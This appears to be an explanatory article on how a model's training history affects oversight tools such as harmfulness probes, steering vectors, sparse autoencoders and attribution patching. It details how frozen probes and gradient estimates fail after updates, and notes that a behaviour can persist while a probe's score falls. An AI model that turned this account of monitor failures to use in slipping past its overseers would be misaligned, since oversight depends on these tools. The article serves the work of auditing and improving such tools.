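# How a model's training history affects which oversight tools work on it

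## What are the oversight tools, and what does each assume about the model?

Besides checking an AI language model's answers, developers and outside auditors use oversight tools, methods that read or deliberately change the numbers the model computes to produce those answers. Some of these tools watch for harmful requests in live use, and others help researchers find the part of a model that produces some behaviour. Each tool rests on assumptions about how the model arranges these numbers, and that arrangement results from training. A model's training history is everything its developer did to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before the audit, including the choice of data and objectives, fine-tuning and compression. When developers train a model further, they save the updated weights as a new checkpoint, and an assumption that held for the old checkpoint may fail for the new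 one.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, for example to score each prompt for harmfulness. When a developer updates the model, an auditor has to decide whether to trust a probe that worked on the previous version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a case of this kind. Shire and Kim fitted a probe on the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and set it to flag about 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran it, unchanged, on the version that the developer had trained to follow instructions. The probe was almost as good as before by the usual measure of a detector's quality, but the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that means about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

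The discrepancy arises because the usual measure, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't depend on the threshold at which a probe flags prompts. A probe gives every prompt a score and flags those at or above a threshold chosen by whoever deploys it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged at that threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, two harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the threshold is 4.5. The AUC is 1 and there are no false positives. If every score rises by 2, the ranking stays the same and the AUC is still 1, but half of the harmless prompts are now above the threshold. In the Mistral case, the AUC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would have passed the probe.

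### Activations, the residual stream and gradients

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a long list of numbers, and revises those numbers layer by layer. The values it computes for an input are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the model's weights stay the same.

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, describes the feature of this design that makes the tools possible, a running total called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which mostly moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each token. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. At any layer, the stream equals the token's starting numbers plus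 everything the layers so far have added.

In Mistral-7B, the residual stream at one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in such a space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the point lies along that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and most of the tools below depend on it.

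Several of the tools also need gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. After a forward pass, which runs a prompt through the model, a single backward pass computes the gradient for every activation, so gradients take little compute.

### Tools that researchers fit once and reuse

To make a probe, a researcher runs prompts from two labelled classes through the model, collects the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier to tell the classes apart. A linear probe computes score = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is the direction that best separates the classes and *b* is a constant. The model computes *h* anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to catch requests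 for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs in its Gemini models. The best ones in the paper did about as well as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

A probe can read a property that the model does not use. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", which a model has to complete with a verb. One probe predicts from the activations at the gap whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. Another predicts the same for the noun just before the gap ("keys"), which does not affect the verb's form in English grammar. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's unsolved problems that probes detect correlations, which may not be causal.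 This limit applies to any model, however it was trained. It may not matter much for a probe used as an alarm, which only requires the information to be present.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually compute it as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. For a refusal vector, they take the average on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on similar prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model towards complying.

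Probes and steering vectors both begin with a concept that the researcher has named in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can in principle find something that no auditor thought to look for. An SAE is a small network with an encoder that turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the nonzero values. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and labels it. Barez and colleagues mention, as an illustration, a feature for "confessing previous faults".

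Probes, steering vectors and SAEs assume, above all, that a concept's direction in activation space is stable. A tool fitted on an old checkpoint works on a new one only if the concept still lies in the same direction. The arithmetic of the residual stream doesn't guarantee this. One could rotate every direction in the stream, adjust the layers to match, and get a model with the same outputs on which every saved probe fails. Further training starts from the existing weights and seldom changes the directions so drastically, but nothing in it keeps them fixed. Barez and colleagues report that probes and SAEs fitted at one checkpoint degrade at others for this reason.

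The saved tools also assume that the scale of the model's activations hasn't changed. A probe has a fixed threshold, and some SAEs have a fixed cut-off for each feature, below which the feature counts as off. A steering vector has a strength chosen by trial on the old model, and if the activations have since grown, the same strength has less effect.

### Tools that run afresh on each model

The auditor computes saliency and patching afresh on each checkpoint, so neither relies on a direction that was found on an earlier checkpoint and may no longer fit.

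A saliency method scores each part of the input by how much it matters to an output, usually using the gradient. If a model classifies the review "a dull plot, but the acting saved it" as positive, a saliency map might give "saved" the highest score. Such maps show little about what happens between input and output. Barez and colleagues add that different methods can disagree about the same prediction, and that some produce nearly the same map even when the model's weights change, which makes them poorly suited to comparing checkpoints.

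Activation patching tests an internal part of the model directly. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right next word is "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". While running the second prompt, the researcher replaces a single activation with its value from the first and measures how far the answer moves back toward "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, the swap works in the early layers at the token for the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where it works shifts to the end of the prompt, which shows the route the information takes through the model.

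Each swap requires a forward pass, and a large model has many activations to swap. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold when testing every attention head (a unit of the attention module) at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family.

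Attribution patching uses less compute than activation patching, but like gradient-based saliency, it assumes that the output responds almost linearly to changes. Both methods estimate a change's effect by extending the slope at one point in a straight line. Activation patching doesn't need this assumption because it runs the model with the activation swapped. However, a model may carry the same information along several routes, so changing one of them can make little difference to the output.

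### The stages of a training history

The weights that an auditor receives are the last in a series of checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of open models in which each training stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. The 32-billion-weight model went through pretraining, four rounds of mid-training (further training on selected data) and then fine-tuning on demonstrations. Somebody could have fitted a probe after any of these six stages, not counting any reinforcement learning.

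In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text and code. This produces a base model, which is fluent and knowledgeable but not yet an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on the same kind of prediction, using a much smaller set of example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as shaping how the model responds more than adding new abilities.

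Preference training adjusts a model using comparisons between answers. In its simplest common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer shows the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to favour the preferred one. DPO needs no reinforcement learning and no separate model to predict people's ratings, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Some developers skip preference training, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes as common when the aim is reasoning or agent work with results that a program can check.

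Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, a reward scores it based on, for example, whether the code passed its tests or the rater liked it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers typically go back and forth between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification. The training stages therefore don't always run in order, and two checkpoints a month apart may differ by several small rounds of different kinds of training.

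Three more operations often come late, sometimes at the hands of a customer.

- LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000.
- Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 in place of 16.
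- Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student has weights of its own, and if its activations are lists of a different length, the teacher's probe cannot run on it at all.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, observes that deployed models routinely go through quantization and LoRA without anyone refitting the probe attached to them. A model's training history also includes how long each stage runs and whether it uses weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights at every step) or adversarial training on inputs altered to cause errors.

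### Four ways a reading goes wrong

A tool still returns a number after any of these changes, whether or not its assumptions hold. The number can mislead because the signal is gone or has moved, the threshold no longer fits, or an approximation fails. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one has occurred.

A frozen probe stops separating harmful prompts from harmless ones both when the signal disappears and when it moves to a different direction. Fitting a new probe on the new checkpoint can distinguish these cases. If the new probe works, the signal has moved, which is mostly what Duan found after fine-tuning. If the new probe also fails, the signal may be gone, or the model may hold it in a form too complicated for that kind of probe.

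A probe's score can fall during training both because the signal has moved and because some of it has vanished. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through RL on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. This does not show that half of the signal moved and half vanished, because, according to the paper, the comparison does not separate the two.

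Fine-tuning can move the signal that an oversight tool reads, which is most dangerous when the change looks like an improvement. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a frozen probe's score for an unwanted behaviour can fall during fine-tuning while the behaviour persists, so an auditor could mistake the falling score for progress. SAEs can lead to the opposite mistake, since Barez and colleagues point out that a feature whose direction has only rotated can look like a new one that fine-tuning created.

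A threshold can stop fitting even when the signal is intact and has hardly moved, as in the Mistral case. There, harmful and harmless scores both rose after the update, so the probe also caught more of the harmful prompts, 79% compared with 40% before. The error can also go in the other direction. Between two later instruction-tuned versions of the same model, Shire and Kim saw the share of harmful prompts caught drop from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. This failure is the easiest to detect, because the auditor can run known harmless prompts through the new model and count the flags. A sharp drop in that count matters as much as a rise, since it can mean the probe now misses harmful prompts.

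Gradient-based tools can also fail because their straight-line approximation is poor, which is a separate problem from using an old checkpoint. Suppose an output probability depends on an internal quantity *x* through an S-shaped curve, and *x* is 10. The probability is 0.99995 and the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of about 0.00005. Moving *x* to −10 would reduce the probability to nearly zero, but the straight-line estimate is a drop of less than 0.001. This is called saturation, where small changes do almost nothing although a large one would alter the output. Training can push a model into or out of saturation, and the tool gives no warning. Nanda found that attribution patching worked decently for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the whole residual stream, where a swap changes a great deal at once. Nanda recommends treating the estimates as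 a shortlist and running real activation patching on the top-ranked parts. This catches parts that the estimate overrates, but it misses parts hidden by saturation because they never reach the shortlist.

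## When do gradient-based tools misjudge what matters inside a model?

Gradient-based saliency and attribution patching assume that a model's output changes in proportion to the size of a change, so they can misjudge the effect of a large one, such as deleting a word or swapping an activation. Even an exact measurement of that effect can mislead if another part of the model compensates for the change.

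### Saturation and integrated gradients

The function 1 − exp(−5*x*) rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. Moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.993, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. A saliency method that multiplies this gradient by the change in *x* therefore gives *x* a score of 0.034, about a thirtieth of its real effect. The same method overstates the effect fivefold if it uses the gradient at *x* = 0, which is 5.

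In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for this flattening in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the score rose to 0.997. They then brightened thirty random images from black to their normal levels. For most, the score levelled off at about a fifth of normal brightness. The network's last step converts scores into probabilities, which must flatten near 1, but the scores before that step also levelled off, as did the activations in the middle layers.

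Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a repair, integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input *x*′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change:

score of feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × average of ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* along the line from *x*′ to *x*

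Here *F* is the model's output. In the example above, the average gradient between 0 and 1 now includes the steep part of the curve and equals 0.993, the full effect. With many features, the scores always add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline.

A computer approximates the average by taking gradients at separate points. The example gives 0.766 with 10 evenly spaced points and 0.944 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point needs its own gradient, so using 50 points takes 50 times as much compute as plain saliency.

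Language models also lack an obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing every word's vector with zeros, which corresponds to no real text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models because part of the path runs through inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example in which the whole path lies in a flat region, so every score is zero. Zero is the correct total for that comparison because the output is the same at both ends of the path. With the same baseline, an input whose path left the flat region would get a positive score. Because the scores depend on the baseline and path, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) asks researchers to report both with the result.

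Straight paths cause the same difficulty when researchers look for circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the gradients, which gave more faithful circuits. But using more than about five steps made the results worse, because the path became unstable near its end.

### The error in attribution patching

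Let *a* be a component's activation on one prompt and *a* + δ its value on the other. Let *M* be a score read from the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word, with everything else about the prompt held fixed. The true effect of the swap, which activation patching measures, is Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*). Taylor's theorem expands this effect into a series of terms:

Δ = ∇*M* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + Φ(δ)

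Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient times the change. Its error is therefore ½ δᵀ*H*δ plus the remainder Φ(δ). The Hessian, *H*, is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as *a* moves. δᵀ*H*δ is a single number, the curvature in the direction of the swap.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that if the curvature changes smoothly, the remainder grows at most with the cube of the size of the swap. Halving a swap then halves the estimate, cuts the curvature term to a quarter, and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. This fits Nanda's observation that attribution patching works for the output of one attention head but not for the whole residual stream.

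A badly chosen score *M* can also make the estimate useless. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero in the unmodified model and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that the method therefore fails outright, and uses task-specific scores instead. This failure would occur however the model was trained.

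To find out which estimates to distrust, Zhang and Wang divide the curvature term by the estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2 |∇*M* · δ|)

A score far below 1 means the curvature term is small compared with the estimate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the score takes one extra backward pass and no activation patching. For the curve 1 − exp(−5*x*) and a move from 1 to 0, the score is 2.5, so an auditor would know not to trust the gradient estimate of 0.034.

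A neuron's effect on the output depends on the curvature of the whole network, because a change in the neuron passes through every later layer. The neuron's local curvature takes less computation to find, since its activation function (the fixed curve that turns its input into its output) has a known second derivative, but it is a poor substitute. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

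### What a correction recovers

Adding the curvature term to the estimate helps when the swap is small, but can overshoot when the swap is large. If *x* moves from 0 to 1 in the example, the plain estimate is 5 and the curvature term is −12.5, so the corrected estimate is −7.5, which is further from the true 0.993 and has the wrong sign. Dividing the move into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.786. If *x* instead moves from 1 to 0, starting where the curve is flat, a single correction raises the estimated size of the effect only from 0.034 to 0.118, while five corrected steps raise it to 0.867.

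Zhang and Wang tested both versions on models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. In one task, which Nanda also used, the model chose between two names. In another, it completed a fact after a random token had replaced the third token of the prompt. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
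|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Five steps removed most of the error on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one step overshot and more than doubled the error, as in the example above. On factual prompts, neither version recovered much, so an auditor studying how a model recalls facts should not assume the corrected numbers are accurate. Integrated gradients with ten points did no better on the Gemma-2-2B facts, at 40.6%. It also needs a lot of compute in larger models. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task at 8 billion weights when they applied it to each attention head separately, compared with 2.4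 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction.

The reliability score lets an auditor correct only the doubtful estimates. On the name task in GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. However, the score produces many false positives. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged were that far off. Most of the difficulty came from components whose activations barely changed or whose true effects were tiny, where an error matters less.

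Attribution patching can make large errors in estimating effect sizes and still find most of the components worth checking. On the name task in GPT-2, it found 95% of the 20 most important attention heads without the correction and all of them with it. But individual errors can still be serious. One head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by uncorrected attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

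In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) improve the estimates without using second derivatives. They noticed that many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt. They therefore run activation patching on a small, varied sample of components, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates. Across three tasks on Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 14% to 18%, with exact measurements of 1% of the neurons in each layer tested.

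Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so researchers can learn a correction once and reuse it. Reusing a correction cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues fitted and used each correction on the same model. An auditor who applied one to a later checkpoint would have to assume that further training had not changed the errors, much as an auditor using a frozen probe assumes that the direction it reads has not changed.

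### Saturation, cancellation and redistribution in attention

Some of these errors come from the attention mechanism. An attention head scores each token it can read by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traced many of the important components that attribution patching missed to saturated attention. When one attention score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1, and a small change in the query or key hardly affects it, but swapping in the key from another prompt may reduce it to almost nothing. The paper's method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together,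 this takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the exact attention calculation accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

Important components can also get low scores because two effects nearly cancel. A component affects the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by about 11%, it becomes −1.00, and the component appears to have no effect. AtP\* guards against this by repeating the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This disrupts the cancellation but requires one backward pass per layer.

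Neither fix guarantees that the shortlist includes every important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. This check doesn't require an accurate gradient, so it is useful when a checkpoint's degree of saturation is unknown.

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, found that attention can hide important scores even without saturation. Suppose an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and copies values of 1, 1 and 0 from them. The output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

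The gradient is also zero here. The gradient for a token's score equals the token's weight times the difference between its contribution and the weighted average contribution of all tokens. For the first token, this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. When all the tokens with substantial weight carry similar information, the difference, and so the gradient, is close to zero for each of them.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes how the gradient is calculated without changing the model's predictions. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax with more evenly spread weights, so that tokens with different information count towards the average and the difference no longer vanishes. It also changes how gradients pass through normalization and multiplication. Edin and colleagues scored the resulting explanations by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much the output changed. GIM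 did best in most combinations of the six datasets and seven models, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the change to the softmax sometimes made explanations worse. That model's gradients were about a hundred times as large as the others', but the researchers could not establish whether this was the cause.

Zhang and Wang's results for GIM were much less favourable. In 12 of their 13 comparisons, it estimated the effects of single components less accurately than plain attribution patching did. The two results are compatible because the two groups define importance differently. Edin and colleagues compare redundant scores to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. They want to hold both soldiers responsible, although stopping just one would not have saved the prisoner. Activation patching on one component at a time measures only whether changing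 that component alone changes the outcome, and by this standard the correct effect for each redundant score is zero.

### Redundant components

Gradient-based tools can also underrate whole attention heads and layers when several of them supply the same information. Switching off any one changes little, so each looks dispensable even though the model needs at least one. A better gradient estimate doesn't solve this, because the exact effect of removing one component is small.

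*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tests whether gradient size predicts a component's importance in transformers with four layers and 20 components, trained from scratch either to reverse a list of numbers or to sort it. The models trained on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and were tested on lists of 8 to 11. Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to each component's weights, then the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average value. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting. Across ten sorting models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Gradient size tended to overstate the importance of attention heads in early layers and understate the importance of those in the last layer.

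In the sorting models, removing one of the overrated components reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict. That ratio overstates the gap because it compares the joint drop with the average drop for one component instead of the sum of the individual drops. If the effects were independent, removing four components would still reduce accuracy by only about 12 points. Ye's explanation is that these components compensate for one another.

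This result also makes it less clear that the gradients were wrong. On sorting, removing the top components that the gradients overrated lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for those they underrated. Large gradients had identified components that mattered as a group, which ablating components one at a time had missed. However, the effects varied widely between models, and on the reversal task, removing the underrated components lowered performance more.

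Ye measured weight gradients in small models, which describe how the training loss responds to small changes in the weights. Ye did not test attribution patching, which uses gradients with respect to activations. The correlations of 0.72 and 0.27 therefore don't show how accurate attribution patching would be, even on the same models. Ye left pretrained language models to future work.

Large pretrained models have redundant components. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads favoured the learned answer. Switching off the whole group changed the answer in some examples, and in 85.5% of those, switching off a single head was never enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's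 effect. The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but the models come from different developers and also differ in their training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

Backup can also appear only after a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer changed its output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by switching off random units during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, sometimes overcorrecting. Part of it came from the final normalization step, which rescales whatever signal remains.

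Some apparent compensation may not involve backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads already oppose a component in the intact model, so removing the component also weakens their opposition. On the name task, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were opposing heads. Whether the compensation comes from backup or weakened opposition, the drop in the output understates the removed component's contribution.

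An auditor can look for hidden backups by removing components in groups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main circuit for a behaviour and then tests the remaining components again. Some that had looked weak become important, and the method adds them to the circuit. In a safety audit, disabling only the first circuit could leave the behaviour in place.

### How training might produce these conditions

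These experiments show when gradient-based tools fail, but not which kinds of training make a model saturated, strongly curved or redundant. Nearly all of them use finished models. Models that differ in their errors, as Pythia-410M and GPT-2 do on the same name task, also differ in size, data and architecture, not just in the length and method of training.

The 2016 study of Inception comes closest to explaining the role of training. In it, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that the gradients of important features saturate only later in training, once the network has learned those features well. If so, longer training could make saliency less informative about the features a model relies on most, perhaps as its logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) grow. The researchers did not test this by following a network through training. Ye also left open how redundancy develops across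 checkpoints. Answering either question would require measuring both the gradients and the exact effects at successive checkpoints of the same model, while varying one part of its training at a time.

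## Do longer training and weight decay change what the tools report?

Longer training and weight decay both change what oversight tools report, but not in the same direction for every tool. When researchers fit a new probe at each checkpoint of a language model, the probes generally improve as pretraining continues. Gradient-based tools could get worse, because a model that keeps training after it has learned a task can become so confident that its output saturates. The evidence for this second effect comes from small networks and arithmetic, not from tests of the tools on language models.

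In this research, overtraining a small network means continuing to train it after its accuracy on the training examples has levelled off. Overtraining a language model means training it on far more text than the optimal amount for the compute, which is roughly 20 tokens per weight.

### Why logits keep growing

A classifier's last step turns its logits into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. Suppose there are two classes and the right one's logit is higher by 2. The right answer then has a probability of 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits widens the gap to 4, which raises the probability to 0.982 and lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing the predicted class. If the right answer's logit is lower by 2, doubling both logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Scaling up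 the logits therefore raises the loss on any training examples the classifier gets wrong, but once it gets them all right, scaling up always lowers the total loss.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this naïve loss minimization. In a simple network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the logits by *c* to the power of the number of layers. With three layers, a 10% increase in the weights raises the logits by 33%. Transformers follow this rule only approximately, but in all the models Prieto and colleagues studied, scaling up just the last layer also scales up the logits.

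They trained small networks, including a one-layer transformer, on tasks such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. Networks can show grokking on such tasks, meaning they first memorize the training examples and only much later answer unseen ones correctly. Once a network had fitted every training example, its updates turned towards the direction that only scales up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and that direction reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

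Without weight decay, the logits can grow until rounding errors stop training. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. With two classes, once the correct class's logit is about 16 higher than the other, its computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The correct class then contributes nothing to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic reaches this point earlier in training. A saliency method that differentiates the same loss at the same precision would lose that part of the gradient too.

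Weight decay opposes this growth directly, because shrinking the weights pulls them back along the direction in which scaling up pushes them. Take a model with one adjustable scale *k* and one training example, on which the right answer leads by *k*. Add a penalty on large weights, which for plain gradient descent is equivalent to weight decay:

total loss = ln(1 + e^(−*k*)) + (λ/2)*k*²

If λ is 0, the loss keeps falling as *k* grows, so *k* never converges. The best value of *k* is about 5.2 if λ is 0.001 and about 3.4 if λ is 0.01.

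Language models seldom meet the condition that triggers this growth. Many different words can follow the same text, so even a very good model can't predict every next token, and excess confidence raises its loss. Unchecked logit growth is more plausible when a developer fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small dataset, or on tokens that the context almost fully determines. Weight decay also has a different main role in pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that large-scale pretraining often passes over the data only once, and that weight decay then mainly keeps training stable and helps it converge.

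### What larger logits do to a gradient estimate

Suppose a model's probability for an answer is *p* = sigmoid(*kz*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), *z* is an internal quantity and *k* is the scale the logits have reached. An auditor patches *z* from 1 to 0, which lowers *p* from above 0.5 to exactly 0.5. The table compares the true drop in *p* with attribution patching's estimates from the gradient at *z* = 1 and at *z* = 0.

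| Scale *k* | True drop in *p* | Estimate from the gradient at *z* = 1 | Estimate from the gradient at *z* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.033 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

At *k* = 1, both estimates are close to the true effect. At *k* = 10, the gradient at *z* = 1 understates the effect about 1,100-fold, while the gradient at *z* = 0 overstates it fivefold and gives an impossible value, since a probability can't change by more than 1. Weight decay reduces the error in this example but doesn't remove it. The gradient at *z* = 1 still understates the effect about 18-fold with the weaker of the two settings above and about fourfold with the stronger one.

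The reliability score that Zhang and Wang proposed, which compares the curvature term with the estimate, detects the errors at *z* = 1 but not at *z* = 0. At *z* = 1 the score is 0.23, 2.5 and 5.0 for the three scales, so it correctly flags the two bad estimates. At *z* = 0 the S-shaped curve is at its midpoint, where its second derivative is zero, so the score is 0 at every scale. An auditor relying on it would accept the estimate of 2.5.

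If all components act through *z*, saturation of this kind shrinks all their estimates on a single prompt by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But it distorts averages over several prompts. If *z* is 1 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, the gradient on the second prompt is 1.3 times the gradient on the first at *k* = 1, and about 2,300 times as large at *k* = 10. The average at *k* = 10 therefore depends almost entirely on the second prompt, where the model is less sure.

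Measuring the logit *kz* instead of the probability removes this error, because the true drop and the estimate from either end are then both *k*. The log-probability, which Zhang and Wang measured, can still give a wrong estimate because it also flattens as *p* approaches 1. At *k* = 10, the true drop in log-probability is 0.693, but the gradient at *z* = 1 gives an estimate of 0.0005.

Switching to the logit can't help if the saturation lies deeper in the network. Suppose that *z* is itself tanh(*u*), which levels off near 1, and that the auditor patches *u* from 3 to 0. The logit drops by 0.995*k*, but the gradient at *u* = 3 gives an estimate of 0.030*k*, which is 34 times too small for any *k*. Attention can saturate in the same way. If training doubles a head's query and key weights and the head's inputs stay the same, its attention scores quadruple. Scores of 1 and 0 for two tokens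 become 4 and 0, the first token's attention weight rises from 0.73 to 0.98, and the gradient of that attention weight with respect to its score falls by more than 90%.

### Readings taken before a model has settled

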